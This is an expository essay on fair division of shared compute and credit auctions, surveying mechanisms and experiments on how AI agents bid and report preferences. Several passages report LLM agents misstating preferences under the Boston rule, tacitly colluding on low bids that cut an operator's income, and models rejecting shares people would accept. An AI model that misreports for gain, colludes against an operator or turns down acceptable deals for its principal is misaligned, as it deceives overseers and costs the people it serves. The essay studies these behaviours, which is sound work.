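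Unmet needs lapse when the subject is a supernova or a decaying sample, but most computing jobs can wait a while, which makes much better guarantees possible. Lin and colleagues study jobs that have a fixed chance of expiring in each round they wait. As that chance falls towards zero, the share of ideal utility that each user can secure over a long period approaches 100 percent. Simple rotation is enough if jobs never expire, but its weakness returns quickly if they do. With 200 users and jobs that last ten rounds on average, picking a user at random each round can give a user as little as 5 percent of its ideal utility.

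Their own rule doesn't use bids. Each user reports how many of its most valuable jobs are waiting, and the operator picks at random among the users that report at least one. For every pair of users, the operator keeps an account of how much one's reports have reduced the other's expected service. A user that has reduced another's expected service too much must report zero until the account recovers. The operator estimates these effects by simulating the queue with and without the actual report.

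All of these rules take the fair shares as given, but someone has to set them. Zachariadis and colleagues interviewed seven British organisations that run, fund or oversee research computing, and found no agreed definition of a fair allocation. Different interviewees cited scientific merit, financial contribution, equal access and national priorities. A pseudo-market can't resolve that disagreement. If a committee sets the shares by reviewing proposals, the shares will be as unreliable as its reviews.

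Existing credit systems may also discourage users from saving. DiRAC, a British computing service for physicists and astronomers, awards processor-hours as credits through peer review. The credits expire every quarter, and the service investigates small projects that use less than 50 percent of their allocation and large ones that use less than 80 percent. These policies keep machines busy, but a group that saves credits for later loses out, as it does under Mirage's savings tax, so it might as well spend them on whatever it has ready to run.

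### Food banks with a currency of their own

Until 2005, Feeding America offered each truckload of food to the food bank at the front of a queue, which had four to six hours to answer. The charity allocates only about a quarter of the food that food banks receive and knew little about the rest. It once offered potatoes to a food bank in Idaho that already had a warehouse full of them. A food bank lost its place in the queue whether it accepted or refused.

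Under the new arrangement, the Choice System, food banks bid for about 50 truckloads a day in two sealed auctions. The winner pays its bid in the charity's currency, called shares. Like Mirage, the charity returns these payments to all participants. It does this every night, in proportion to need, but unlike Mirage it doesn't tax savings. Small food banks can borrow shares or bid jointly for one truckload. Unpopular food can sell at a negative price, so that a food bank earns up to 2,000 shares for taking it.

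The Week's *What happens when America's Soviet-style food banks embrace free-market economics?* reports that 97 percent of the food banks had won at least one load within half a year of the system's opening. The annual supply of food rose by roughly 100 million pounds, from a little over 200 million. Prendergast also estimates that better matching nearly doubled the value of each pound. He told Chicago Booth Magazine, in *How Do You Help Food Banks Get Exactly the Food They Need?*, that the market feeds an extra 60,000 people a day. The system was still in use twenty years after it opened, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025).

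Prendergast helped design the system. The supply figures compare the years before and after it opened, so other changes may account for some of the growth. The food banks' experience doesn't test the one-half theorem, which is about a single instrument and a fixed stock of credits, but it does show that people who distrust markets can use credits for years. One member of the design committee told Prendergast that he ran a food bank because he was a socialist and didn't believe in markets.

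Many directors had never bid online. Feeding America let them describe their needs in broad terms to one of its employees, who then bid for them.

### What an agent would need to know

An AI agent could do that employee's job. The bidding would be the easy part, since most of these strategies don't require forecasting what rivals will do. But the agent would have to judge how tonight compares with future nights, and its principal may be unsure of that too.

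Onyeze and colleagues call it natural for AI agents to scale their principals' values. The agent divides each value by a constant, which it adjusts so that the credits last the season. To do this, it needs a numerical value for every opportunity. Csóka's adaptive strategy also needs the whole range of values the laboratory might have, to rank tonight's value within it. The agent could misjudge what the laboratory wants in any of these estimates.

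Random bidding requires the laboratory to say only whether tonight is among its best nights, and the agent then draws a bid at random. This makes the agent hard to supervise. On the most important night of the year, it may correctly draw a bid of 0.1 and lose, and the laboratory couldn't tell this from carelessness without looking at the agent's bids over many nights.

The rule under which users only ask or stay silent is the easiest to delegate. The agent has to decide whether tonight is among the best quarter of nights the laboratory can expect. If its standard is too low, it spends credits on mediocre nights and runs out, and if its standard is too high, credits go to waste. The laboratory can check for both mistakes by counting how often the agent asks, which should be about one night in four while its credits last.

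## What is a fair share of compute?

Credit auctions take each user's fair share as given and promise the user some fraction of what it could do with that share. For a telescope, a share can be one night in four. A computing cluster is harder to divide because one job needs mostly processors and another mostly memory, and because a group that needs nothing today may need the whole cluster next week.

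The simplest standard is an *equal split*, in which each of n users gets 1/n of the machines. *Max-min fairness* improves on it by giving what one user doesn't need to users who want more. The operator makes the smallest allocation as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on, without giving anyone more than it asked for. Suppose three laboratories want 20, 30 and 80 of a cluster's 80 processors. An equal split would give each about 27, and the first laboratory would leave seven idle. Max-min fairness gives them 20, 30 and 30. The third laboratory can't get more by asking for 800. When the operator divides a single resource once, the rule is strategyproof, meaning that no user can gain by misreporting its needs.

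Three other standards concern the result. An allocation is *envy-free* if no user would rather have another's share. It is *efficient* if nobody could gain without someone else losing. It satisfies the *sharing incentive* if every user does at least as well as it would using only its own fraction of the machines. If an allocation lacks this last property, laboratories that have pooled their machines have a reason to take them back.

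These standards can conflict even when two people divide three goods, as in an example from *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025). Suppose two laboratories are dividing three computers. Laboratory A values the computers at 45, 20 and 35, and laboratory B values them at 35, 40 and 25.

| Aim | A gets | B gets | Value to A | Value to B | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
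| Highest total value | First and third | Second | 80 | 40 | B envies A |
| Most for the worse-off | First | Second and third | 45 | 65 | A envies B |
| Equal value | Third | First | 35 | 35 | A envies B, and the second is idle |
| No envy | First | Second | 45 | 40 | The third is idle |

No division of all three computers avoids envy. Each laboratory values the set at 100, so it envies the other unless it gets at least 50. No single computer is worth that much to either of them, so each would need two of the three.

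The conflict disappears if A and B can each have half the first computer's time. A then also takes the third computer and B the second, and each gets a value of 57.5. Neither envies the other, and neither could gain without the other losing. Processor time can usually be divided this way, which makes it easier for a cluster's operator to meet several standards at once.

### Processors and memory together

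In *Dominant Resource Fairness*, Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues (2011) looked for a rule that would keep the advantages of max-min fairness when jobs need several resources. Their talk slides, *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, begin with an obvious candidate, which adds each user's percentage of the processors to their percentage of the memory and makes the totals equal across users.

Suppose a cluster has 70 processors and 70 gigabytes of memory. One user's tasks each need 2 processors and 2 gigabytes, while the other's need 1 and 2. A rule that equalizes the users' combined totals of processors and gigabytes gives the first user 30 of each, enough for 15 tasks, and the second 20 processors and 40 gigabytes, enough for 20. The first user gets 43 percent of each resource. With half the cluster to itself, it could run 17.5 tasks, so it would be better off with an even split than under this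 rule.

*Dominant resource fairness* applies max-min fairness to each user's share of its *dominant resource*, the resource of which it takes the largest fraction. In the standard example, a cluster has 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. A genetics group's tasks each need 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, or 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so its dominant resource is memory. A physics group's tasks each need 3 processors and 1 gigabyte, or 1/3 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so its dominant resource is processors.

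The scheduling software always gives the next task to the group with the smaller dominant share. Both start at zero, so it can begin with either.

| Next task goes to | Genetics group's share of memory | Physics group's share of processors | Processors in use | Gigabytes in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetics | 2/9 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Physics | 2/9 | 3/9 | 4 | 5 |
| Genetics | 4/9 | 3/9 | 5 | 9 |
| Physics | 4/9 | 6/9 | 8 | 10 |
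| Genetics | 6/9 | 6/9 | 9 | 14 |

The genetics group runs three tasks and the physics group two, and each has two thirds of the resource it uses most. With half the cluster each, they could have run only 2.25 and 1.5 tasks, respectively. Neither group would prefer the other's share, since the genetics group could run only half a task on the physics group's 2 gigabytes, and the physics group only one on the genetics group's 3 processors. Four gigabytes stay idle because neither group can use them without a free processor.

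### Users who gamed the scheduler

A group gains nothing by overstating its needs under this rule. Suppose the software can divide tasks, and the physics group claims that each of its tasks needs 4 processors rather than 3. The group still gets 6 processors, because its dominant share is still two thirds, but it gets only 1.5 gigabytes, enough for one and a half tasks instead of two. If it instead claims to need 2 gigabytes per task rather than 1, it gets the same 6 processors and extra memory it can't use.

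The second lie would work in a market. According to Ghodsi and colleagues, if each group started with half of everything and traded at market prices, the genetics group would end up with 91 percent of the memory and the physics group with 55 percent of the processors. The market would make fuller use of the cluster because nothing would stand idle. But the physics group could raise its share of the processors to 60 percent by claiming to need 2 gigabytes per task.

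Data-centre users have exploited cruder rules. One cloud provider set separate quotas for two stages of data processing, "map" tasks, which work through the data in pieces, and "reduce" tasks, which combine the results. Some users found that the map quota was low, so they ran their map work in reduce slots. A search company gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, for example 80 percent of the time, so users wrote loops that did nothing except occupy the processor.

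Under dominant resource fairness, an empty loop would count towards its owner's share, so it would use up time that the owner could have spent on real work. Awkwardly, the rule can also give a user less when the cluster grows. If the operator doubles the memory in the example to 36 gigabytes, each genetics task takes only 1/9 of it, and the group needs more tasks to reach the same dominant share. It then runs 4.5 tasks, and the physics group drops from 2 to 1.5. Ghodsi and colleagues point out that every efficient rule that guarantees each user its fraction can have this effect.

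### When the user is an AI agent

Dominant resource fairness assumes that a user's tasks need resources in fixed proportions, but an AI agent's needs change as it works. A coding agent may call a language model dozens of times for one task, and each call includes the growing record of its work. While the agent waits for a test to finish, the server can keep that record in memory to speed up the next call, but other agents can't use that memory. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that policies designed to make servers faster often left some agents in long queues.

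They measure fairness in time, because a shortage of any resource shows up as delay. An agent's *slowdown* is

S = (T_shared + T_queue) / T_alone

or its running time on the shared server plus its waiting time, divided by the time it would have needed alone. Time spent on outside tools, such as running tests, doesn't count.

Suppose an agent's task would take 10 minutes with a server to itself but takes 30 minutes when the server is shared, a slowdown of 3. Whether this is unfair depends on how crowded the server was. If two tasks shared it throughout, an equal share would have been 15 minutes' worth of work. The agent completed only 10, so its normalised slowdown is 15/10, or 1.5, and it got less than its share. If four tasks shared the server throughout, an equal share would have been 7.5 minutes' worth, so the normalised slowdown is 0.75 and the agent got more than its share.

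The Duru scheduler gives priority to agents that have fallen behind by this measure. In tests with three language models, it cut the 99th-percentile ratio by an average of 44 percent. It completed between 92 and 127 percent as much work as the best existing systems, so improving fairness slowed the work slightly in some tests but not in others.

Duru uses hardware measurements, not agents' reports, to estimate how long each step would have taken if it had run alone, which leaves agents little room to misreport. In the researchers' checks, these estimates were never off by more than about 4 percent. But the equal shares go to tasks rather than principals. An agent gains nothing by starting helpers, because they split its share, but a principal that starts ten separate tasks would get ten shares unless the operator groups them.

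### Lending without repayment

A scheduler like Duru compares agents over the course of a task. It gives a laboratory no priority today for having left its machines to others last month. Applying max-min fairness separately in each round also gives no credit for past sharing. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) illustrates this with three laboratories that each contribute one machine to a pool. Laboratories A and B want two machines every week for three weeks. Laboratory C wants none for the first two weeks and six in the third.

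| Rule | A's total | B's total | C's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min fairness every week | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Max-min fairness on running totals | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each laboratory wants six machine-weeks in total. Under weekly max-min fairness, A and B split C's machine for two weeks, and in the third week each laboratory gets one machine. C does no worse than it would have alone, so the sharing incentive holds, but it has lent two machine-weeks and received nothing in return.

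The obvious remedy is *dynamic* max-min fairness, which applies max-min fairness to running totals. In the example, C then gets all three machines in the third week. But a laboratory can lose out under this rule even if it never borrowed anything. Suppose A and B each contribute a machine, and for ten days A uses its own while B's sits idle. If both then want two machines a day, B gets both machines for the next five days, until the totals are equal. A loses the use of its own machine for those five days, although it took nothing from B.

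Karma, a rule published in 2023, tries to limit this harm. As Zahedi and Freeman describe it, each user is guaranteed a chosen fraction of its own machines in every round, and the rest go first to the users with the lowest totals. Users earn credits when others borrow machines they have given up, and lose credits when they borrow. If users are guaranteed all of their own machines, the sharing incentive holds. With a smaller fraction, some users can still end up worse off than they would be alone. Karma's designers proved guarantees only for a fraction of zero, where Karma is the same as dynamic max-min fairness.

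Running totals also give users a reason to lie about their demand. Under dynamic max-min fairness with one resource, overstating demand never helps, but understating it can, because a user that takes less today has a lower total and so gets priority tomorrow. Fikioris, Agarwal and Tardos (2021), in *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands*, proved that misreporting can raise a user's total by at most half. In the worst cases they constructed, it raised the total by about 41 percent. They doubt that many users would try it, because a user must know everyone's future demands to lie successfully, and a wrong guess leaves the user with less. An AI agent that forecasts the cluster's load every hour would be better placed to try than a person.

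Zahedi and Freeman propose a standard for repaying lenders called *credit fairness*. An operator meets it if it can keep accounts that follow these rules. A user earns credits when others use its machines, and the total number of credits never grows. A user in credit can always have at least its own machines, while a user in debt is guaranteed its own machines minus what it owes. Each user's entitlement is its own machines plus its credits or minus its debts, and no user gets more than its entitlement while another that wants more has less than its own. In the ten-day example, B earns no credits because nobody used its idle machine, so A keeps its own machine. An efficient rule that meets this standard also satisfies the sharing incentive.

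Zahedi and Freeman's own rule, LendRecoup, is both efficient and credit-fair. It first meets each user's demand up to the number of its own machines plus its credits or minus its debts, then gives anything left to the users with the lowest totals. It isn't strategyproof, and they prove that no rule that treats all users alike can have all three properties. In their proof, a laboratory needs its one machine in the first round but claims to need nothing, so another laboratory borrows the machine and goes deeper into debt. The first laboratory loses one machine-round immediately but gains one and a half in later rounds, which raises its total from 4 to 4.5. An operator can have any two of the three properties. For example, letting everyone keep their own machines is credit-fair and strategyproof, but it wastes machines their owners don't need.

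Zahedi and Freeman compared the rules in simulations with 50 users, based on a month of records from a Google cluster in 2011. Total use of the machines was the same under every rule. Dynamic max-min fairness and Karma left about 36 percent of users worse off than if they had used only their own machines, although the worst-off lost only about 4 percent. LendRecoup left nobody worse off, but it evened out users' totals less. Relative to what each user had contributed, the worst-off user got 26 percent as much as the best-off under LendRecoup, about 40 percent under the other two, and 8 percent under ordinary max-min fairness. Workloads from 2011 may be a poor guide to clusters full of AI agents, but the choice between protecting lenders and equalising totals would remain.

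### Equal credits for every agent

LendRecoup depends on knowing who contributed which machines, but when the public has paid for a cluster, no user has a machine to lend. For such shared pools, *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) suggests giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency. The users' AI agents would then bid for computing power, data sets and priority slots, and each agent might need its user's approval for large bids.

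The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined an auction among people with equal means. The auction's result should pass his *envy test*, meaning that no user would prefer another's purchases and leftover currency to its own. It passes if everyone faces the same prices, because a user who preferred another's purchases could have bought them with the same budget.

An allocation can pass the test and still meet some groups' needs better than others'. Suppose four groups share 1,000 processor-hours a month, and each has 100 credits to spend. If they all spend everything, an hour costs 0.4 credits and each group gets 250 hours. A group whose experiments take 50 hours each can complete five a month, while a climate group whose simulations take 600 hours each must save for more than two months to run one. The climate group still doesn't envy any other group, because none has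 more hours than it does.

This objection is more serious when users did not choose their need. A group that chose a question that needs a lot of computing can perhaps accept fewer answers, and Tomašev and colleagues want the result to reflect what people choose to pursue. It is harder to ask the same of a hospital that needs more computing because its patients have a rare disease. The operator could give such users more credits, as Feeding America does for food banks that serve more poor people. But Feeding America can count poor people, whereas a laboratory largely estimates its own need for processors, so it would have an incentive to exaggerate when requesting credits instead of when bidding.

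Tomašev and colleagues raise two other objections to their own proposal: better agents may get more for the same currency, and some people will have no agent at all. They also warn that one user could pose as several to collect extra endowments, and suggest credentials that prove each account belongs to a different person. A research cluster would need something similar for laboratories, which could otherwise split in two on paper. A market with equal budgets also isn't strategyproof, as the physics group's lie about memory shows, though a single user among hundreds would have much less effect on prices. The proposal is a sketch that Tomašev and colleagues haven't tested.

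### If a language model divides the machines

An operator could also ask a language model to divide the resource fairly instead of using a formula. A model could take account of a written explanation, which a scheduling rule could not process. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) tested this in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024. They told each model how much every person valued every item and asked it to allocate the items "fairly".

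The models mostly gave items to whoever valued them most, and achieved 92 to 94 percent of the highest possible total value. But they averaged only between 17 and 36 percent on a relaxed form of envy-freeness, which allows one person to envy another only if removing one item from the other's share would end the envy. A standard algorithm scored 100 percent on that measure and still achieved 86 percent of the highest possible total value. Describing the items as machines and the people as company teams made little difference.

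A model that behaves like this would be easy to exploit if it were the operator, since an agent could probably get more for its laboratory by doubling every valuation it reports. The models were fairer on real cases from Spliddit, a website for dividing goods, where each person's valuations must add up to 1,000. A fixed total, like a fixed budget of credits, also prevents users from inflating everything at once. Cookson and colleagues found that models followed a particular standard best when it was stated as a mathematical problem without mentioning fairness, although Claude still favoured total value. An operator who can state the problem mathematically can often solve it with ordinary software and use the model only to read the requests.

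Hosseini and Khanna compared four models of the same generation with people on ten small problems. People often chose the division that made everyone about equally well off, while the models rarely did unless that division also met another standard. But when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could pick from a list of divisions, they consistently preferred the equal ones. Part of the difficulty may therefore have been working out an equal division, which newer models should do better.

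In a more recent audit, *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested several models, including the newer GPT-5.6-Terra. They told each model that it was one of four pirates with a share of ten treasures and asked whether it found the share acceptable, rather than having it divide the treasures itself. They compared the answers with those of 150 people in the same situations.

The models accepted far fewer shares than people did. When everyone's treasure was visible, people accepted 86 percent of the shares that were worth at least a quarter of the total or met one of two weaker standards, while GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 19 percent. More capable models didn't agree with people more often, and GPT-5.6-Terra matched individual people's answers less often than Phi-4 did, though Phi-4 is a much smaller model. The situations left out need and merit, which people often consider when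 they divide things in real life. Nearly all the participants came from the United States and Canada.

The audit is only indirect evidence about a model as operator, but it is directly relevant to an agent that must accept or refuse a share for its principal. A perfectly fair division of indivisible goods often doesn't exist, so an agent that insists on one may turn down microscope sessions that its laboratory would gladly have taken. The wording of the question also matters. When Han and colleagues asked whether a share was acceptable, the models usually compared it with an equal fraction or with the other shares. When asked whether to swap with another pirate, they mostly considered only their own gain. They took more than 80 percent of the swaps that would have helped both sides, while people took fewer than half. A substantial number of people also made swaps that helped the other pirate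 at their own expense, but most models never did.

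## Do AI agents bid as the theory assumes?

Bidding honestly is a bidder's best strategy under a strategyproof rule, but people often don't realise this. In a 1993 experiment by the economists John Kagel and Dan Levin, 67 percent of bids in second-price auctions were above the bidder's true value, and only 27 percent were equal to it. Researchers have since run similar tests on language models, giving each model a private value or a list of preferences and asking it to bid or report.

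### Sealed bids

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran auctions among three copies of the same model. They gave each copy a random value between 0 and 49 and told it to maximise its expected profit. In a second-price auction, the best bid is the value itself. In a first-price auction with three such bidders, it is two thirds of the value if the others also bid two thirds of theirs. The table gives the average distance from the best bid, as a percentage of the average best bid.

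| Bidder | Second-price auction | First-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.6 | 24.8 |
| GPT-4o | 8.7 | 27.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7 | 24.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0 | 27.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.9 | 38.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2 | 0.1 |

GPT-5-mini, the only one of the five models that reasons at length before answering, bid almost perfectly. Three of the other four mostly bid too little in second-price auctions, where people bid too much. The human figures are rough, because Shah and colleagues reconstructed them from published summaries.

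In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) examined the short plans that four older models wrote before bidding, to see why they bid as they did. The most common plan in second-price auctions was to bid just below the value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only when winners pay their own bids. GPT-4o bid between 82 and 88 percent of its value on average whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid, so it seems to have used the same approach in all three auctions.

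These models' average error fell from $3.20 to $1.95 when the instructions explained that a bid determines whether a bidder wins, not what it pays. Bids also improved when the price rose step by step and the model only had to say whether it would stay in. But asking the models what they expected their opponents to do raised the average error from $3.16 to $3.93. A principal who tells its agent to anticipate its rivals may therefore get worse bids, at least from a weak model in an auction where the best bid doesn't depend on what others bid.

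The newer models GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had little room to improve, as their bids differed from their true values by an average of three cents. Zhu and colleagues then reworded the rule without changing the auction, describing the winner's payment as a "price to win" that depended on the other bids. Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose to $8.70. In many of its plans, it had correctly derived the best bid for a first-price auction, but this auction was a different type. The two GPT-5 models were unaffected.

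When an item is worth the same unknown amount to everyone, like a batch of processors of uncertain quality, the winner tends to be whoever overestimated its value most, and a good bidder allows for this. GPT-5-mini also missed the theoretical benchmark in these auctions, by 15 percent under second-price rules and 30 percent under first-price rules. In auctions with a rising price, it stated the right strategy at the start but never worked through the price steps, so Shah and colleagues recorded no bids from it.

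### Five matching rules and free negotiation

Many shared resources go to users without payment. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested rules for *matching*, in which each side ranks the other. At a shared facility, laboratories might rank the instruments while each instrument's managers rank the laboratories. In the experiment, five agents acted as job seekers and five companies had one job each. The researchers also presented the same problem as students applying to high schools and parents applying to nurseries.

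In five of the seven arrangements they compared, each job seeker submitted a ranking of the companies, and software applied one of these rules.

| Rule | How it works | Strategyproof for job seekers? |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Job seekers apply in order of preference. Each company provisionally keeps its best applicant so far, and those it rejects apply to their next choice. | Yes |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA) | The software runs deferred acceptance and looks for job seekers who kept someone else out of a job that they then lost themselves. It removes that job from their lists and runs the procedure again. | No |
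| Boston | Job seekers apply in order of preference, but every acceptance is final immediately. | No |
| Random serial dictatorship | Job seekers choose one at a time in random order, and the companies' preferences don't count. | Yes |
| Top trading cycles | Each job seeker points to a favourite company, and each company to its favourite job seeker. When the pointing forms a loop, the job seekers in it get the companies they pointed to and leave. The rest point again. | Yes |

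Honesty can be risky under the Boston rule. Suppose the virus and battery laboratories both want a new microscope most and an old one second, while the plant laboratory wants the old one most. The new microscope's managers prefer the battery laboratory, and the old one's managers prefer the virus laboratory. If everyone is honest, the virus laboratory loses the new microscope to the battery laboratory and can't get the old one either, because the plant laboratory already has it for good. The virus laboratory would have got the old microscope if it had listed it first. Under deferred acceptance, the plant laboratory would have held the old microscope only provisionally, so the virus laboratory could still have taken it after asking for the new one.

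In the other two arrangements, the agents negotiated freely for up to 30 rounds, with language models also playing the companies. Software paired them at random each round in one arrangement, while job seekers chose which company to contact in the other. Hoshino and colleagues used five sets of preferences and ran 100 trials of each combination of arrangement, story, model and preference set. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2, with GPT-5.2's extended reasoning switched off.

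They judged the results by stability and efficiency. A match is *stable* if no job seeker and company would both rather have each other than what they got. Efficiency counted only the job seekers' gains and losses. A facility should care about stability because, without it, a laboratory can point to an instrument it wanted more than what it got, and whose managers would have preferred that laboratory to the one they got.

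Deferred acceptance produced stable matches in at least 86 percent of trials in every setting, while negotiation between random pairs did so in at most 60 percent. When job seekers chose whom to contact, negotiation produced stable matches in less than about 70 percent of trials in most settings, but in 99 or 100 percent in three. Random serial dictatorship produced efficient matches in at least 99 percent of trials, compared with at most 46 percent for negotiation between random pairs. Negotiation was most efficient with GPT-5.2 on one set of preferences, where job seekers who chose their own contacts reached efficient matches in 84 to 93 percent of trials, sometimes more often than EADA or top trading cycles.

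The rules thus mostly beat negotiation, but the agents negotiated under a harsh restriction. Once a company accepted an applicant, both left the market, so neither could switch if a better partner came along a round later. The Boston rule has the same defect. Agents that could make provisional deals might have done better.

### Who told the truth

Hoshino and colleagues counted a report as truthful if the submitted ranking matched the one they had given the agent.

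| Rule | Truthful reports by AI agents | Truthful reports by people in earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | 95% | about 55% |
| EADA | 87% | about 70% |
| Top trading cycles | mostly 70–90% with Gemini, higher with GPT-5.2 | 56–96% |
| Boston | far fewer than under the other rules | many misreports |

The figures for deferred acceptance and EADA give the best comparison between agents and people, because Hoshino and colleagues reused the instructions and two sets of preferences from one human experiment. People in that experiment were more honest under EADA than under deferred acceptance, even though a clever lie can help the liar only under EADA. The agents were more honest under deferred acceptance, as theory would predict, and were more honest than people under both rules.

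The agents' behaviour fit the theory less well under top trading cycles. Nobody can gain by lying under this rule, yet Gemini was less honest under it than under EADA. GPT-5.2 was generally more honest under top trading cycles. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that some agents didn't follow the complicated procedure or overthought it, but their data can't distinguish between the two explanations. In some labour-market settings, fewer than half the matches under top trading cycles were efficient, though all would have been if the agents had been honest.

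The instructions described each procedure without saying that honesty was the best strategy. Adding that information might be an easy fix. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments with older models, agents using deferred acceptance put 4.2 percent of pairs of schools in the wrong order. The figure fell to 0.2 percent when the instructions explained that a rejection only redirects an application to the next school. Prompting agents to think one rejection ahead raised it to 7.8 percent.

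Some agents named the rule they faced and its best strategy without being asked, presumably because both appeared in their training data. Hoshino and colleagues therefore recommend that designers publish explanations of their rules for future models to learn from. For the same reason, honest bidding under a well-known rule is weak evidence that agents will bid honestly under a rule that a facility has just invented.

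Under the Boston rule, agents misreported their preferences heavily. Those who did often got a company they liked better than the one they would have had if everyone had been honest, and others did worse as a result. Under EADA, misreporting seldom helped and often left the agent worse off, even when the preferences made it possible to gain by misreporting.

Hoshino and colleagues conclude from this that markets of AI agents may need stricter guarantees of strategyproofness than markets of people. The Boston results support this conclusion, but the EADA results support it only weakly, because the agents lied less than people and lied badly. The experiment also made lying as easy as possible by showing every agent everyone's preferences. A laboratory's agent would usually have to infer its rivals' preferences, perhaps from past results like those that Mirage published.

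The results also varied with the story the agents were given, although the mathematics was identical in all three. GPT-5.2 misreported more as a job seeker than as a student or a parent. Across both models and all the arrangements, 60 percent of matches were efficient in the labour market story, compared with 67 percent in each of the other two.

### Dividing bandwidth in proportion to bids

When a resource divides finely, as bandwidth and processor time do, an operator can give everyone a slice at once. Under the *Kelly rule*, which the mathematician Frank Kelly proposed for communication networks in 1997, each user pays its bid and receives a share equal to its bid divided by the sum of all bids:

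dᵢ = C · xᵢ / (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

Here C is the total capacity, xᵢ is user i's bid and dᵢ is the amount it receives. If users treat the price per unit as fixed, this rule divides the capacity in the way that gives the highest total value. But a large user can see that bidding more raises the price of everything it buys, so it bids less.

Suppose one laboratory values a whole cluster at 100, many small ones each value it at 50, and a share of the cluster is worth a proportional amount to each. Total value is highest when the first laboratory gets everything. But if the small laboratories together bid 25, the first does best by also bidding 25. It gets half the cluster, worth 50, for a gain of 25. Doubling its bid would get it two thirds of the cluster, worth about 67, but its gain would fall to 17. The small laboratories get the other half, worth 25 to them, so the total value is 75 rather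 than 100. Johari and Tsitsiklis proved in 2004 that selfish bidding always achieves at least three quarters of the highest possible total value, provided that extra capacity is never worth more to a user than the capacity it already has.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tried the rule with agents running on Google's Gemini Pro. In their main example, two agents each value the whole resource at 2. If both bid selfishly, each bids 0.5 and gets half the resource, which is worth 1, for a gain of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but gains 0.9.

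The agents' bids depended on the prompt. When told to maximise their profit in the current round, they settled on the selfish bids. When told to maximise profit over many rounds, they changed their bids only slowly, and the outcome depended on their starting bids. They reliably reached low bids under a third prompt, which stated that if they all cut their bids by the same factor, everyone would keep the same share and pay less. This prompt also included advice to signal with a low bid, match a cooperative opponent and punish an exploitative one.

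Yao and colleagues conclude that language model agents tend to cooperate when they have the chance. But the third prompt gave the agents most of the plan, and what they did themselves was carry it out without exchanging messages. In one run, an agent that had bid 0.1 while the other bid 0.2 kept its bid at 0.1, reasoning that the other would soon lower its bid too.

The word "cooperate" can also be misleading here. Two users with equal valuations already divide the resource efficiently when they bid selfishly, so the low bids didn't improve the allocation. The users' savings came entirely from the operator, which received 0.2 instead of 1 and would call this collusion if it needed the income.

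Groups of more than two agents approached the best joint result when each agent saw the others' individual bids, but behaved erratically when they saw only the total. An agent needs only the total to calculate its payoff, so a perfectly calculating bidder would have lost little by not seeing individual bids. In a related game in which agents chose quantities instead of bids, an agent retaliated when its partner broke the arrangement, forgave it after a concession, and turned selfish as the last round approached. Agents also stopped cooperating when their valuations were far apart.

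### Auctions for the next step of a task

A learning algorithm can also choose an agent's bids. Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, used one in a market where the scarce item was the right to do the next step of a job. The winner buys the unfinished job, works on it, and auctions the result to whoever does the next step. The last winner collects a reward if the job succeeds. The right to do a step is worth the expected resale price, or the expected reward for the last step, minus the cost of the work.

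A language model did the work, but a small separate neural network set each agent's bid, because language models are poor at estimating their own costs and chances of success. Gemp and colleagues compared three auction formats.

| Format | Buyer pays | Seller receives | How agents bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Its own bid | The buyer's bid | Learned to bid below their estimated value |
| Second-price | The second-highest bid | The highest bid, with the platform paying the difference | Truthfully, by design |
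| Credit-conserving second-price | The second-highest bid | The second-highest bid | Truthfully, by design |

Only the first-price agents could choose whether to bid their true value, so the experiment can't show whether learning bidders would come to bid truthfully in the other two formats. The first-price agents did learn to *shade*, or bid below value, as economic theory predicts. The method that worked best kept separate estimates of what a step was worth and how much to shade. It lowered its bids a little after a win and raised them after a loss.

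Another method, a standard form of reinforcement learning called PPO, compared each profit with a running average of earlier ones. As rivals began to bid more, even a higher bid that won earned less than that average. This counted as a failure, so the algorithm cut its bids further. In a test that required agents to find and summarise news and reference documents, the market completed 73 percent of tasks with the best method and 40 percent with PPO. A single agent using the same small Gemini model completed 48 percent, and a larger Gemini model completed 79 percent at about ten times the market's cost. How an agent learns to bid can therefore matter as much as the auction format.

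The market also needed competition at every step. In a simulated chain of translators, where a finished translation earned $1, some languages had only one possible buyer. Under first-price rules, that buyer learned to bid almost nothing. The translators before it couldn't cover their costs and dropped out. This left others with a single buyer, and eventually the whole market collapsed. Second-price rules kept the chain working, but at one step the platform had to pay the seller 88 cents from its own funds. With four slightly different competitors for each step, every learning method succeeded.

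A lone bidder on Mirage who offered 1 or 2 credits did no such damage, because the supply of motes didn't depend on what anyone paid. Low bids are more dangerous where payments fund the supply, as they do for a company that rents out processors.

### Preferences supplied in advance

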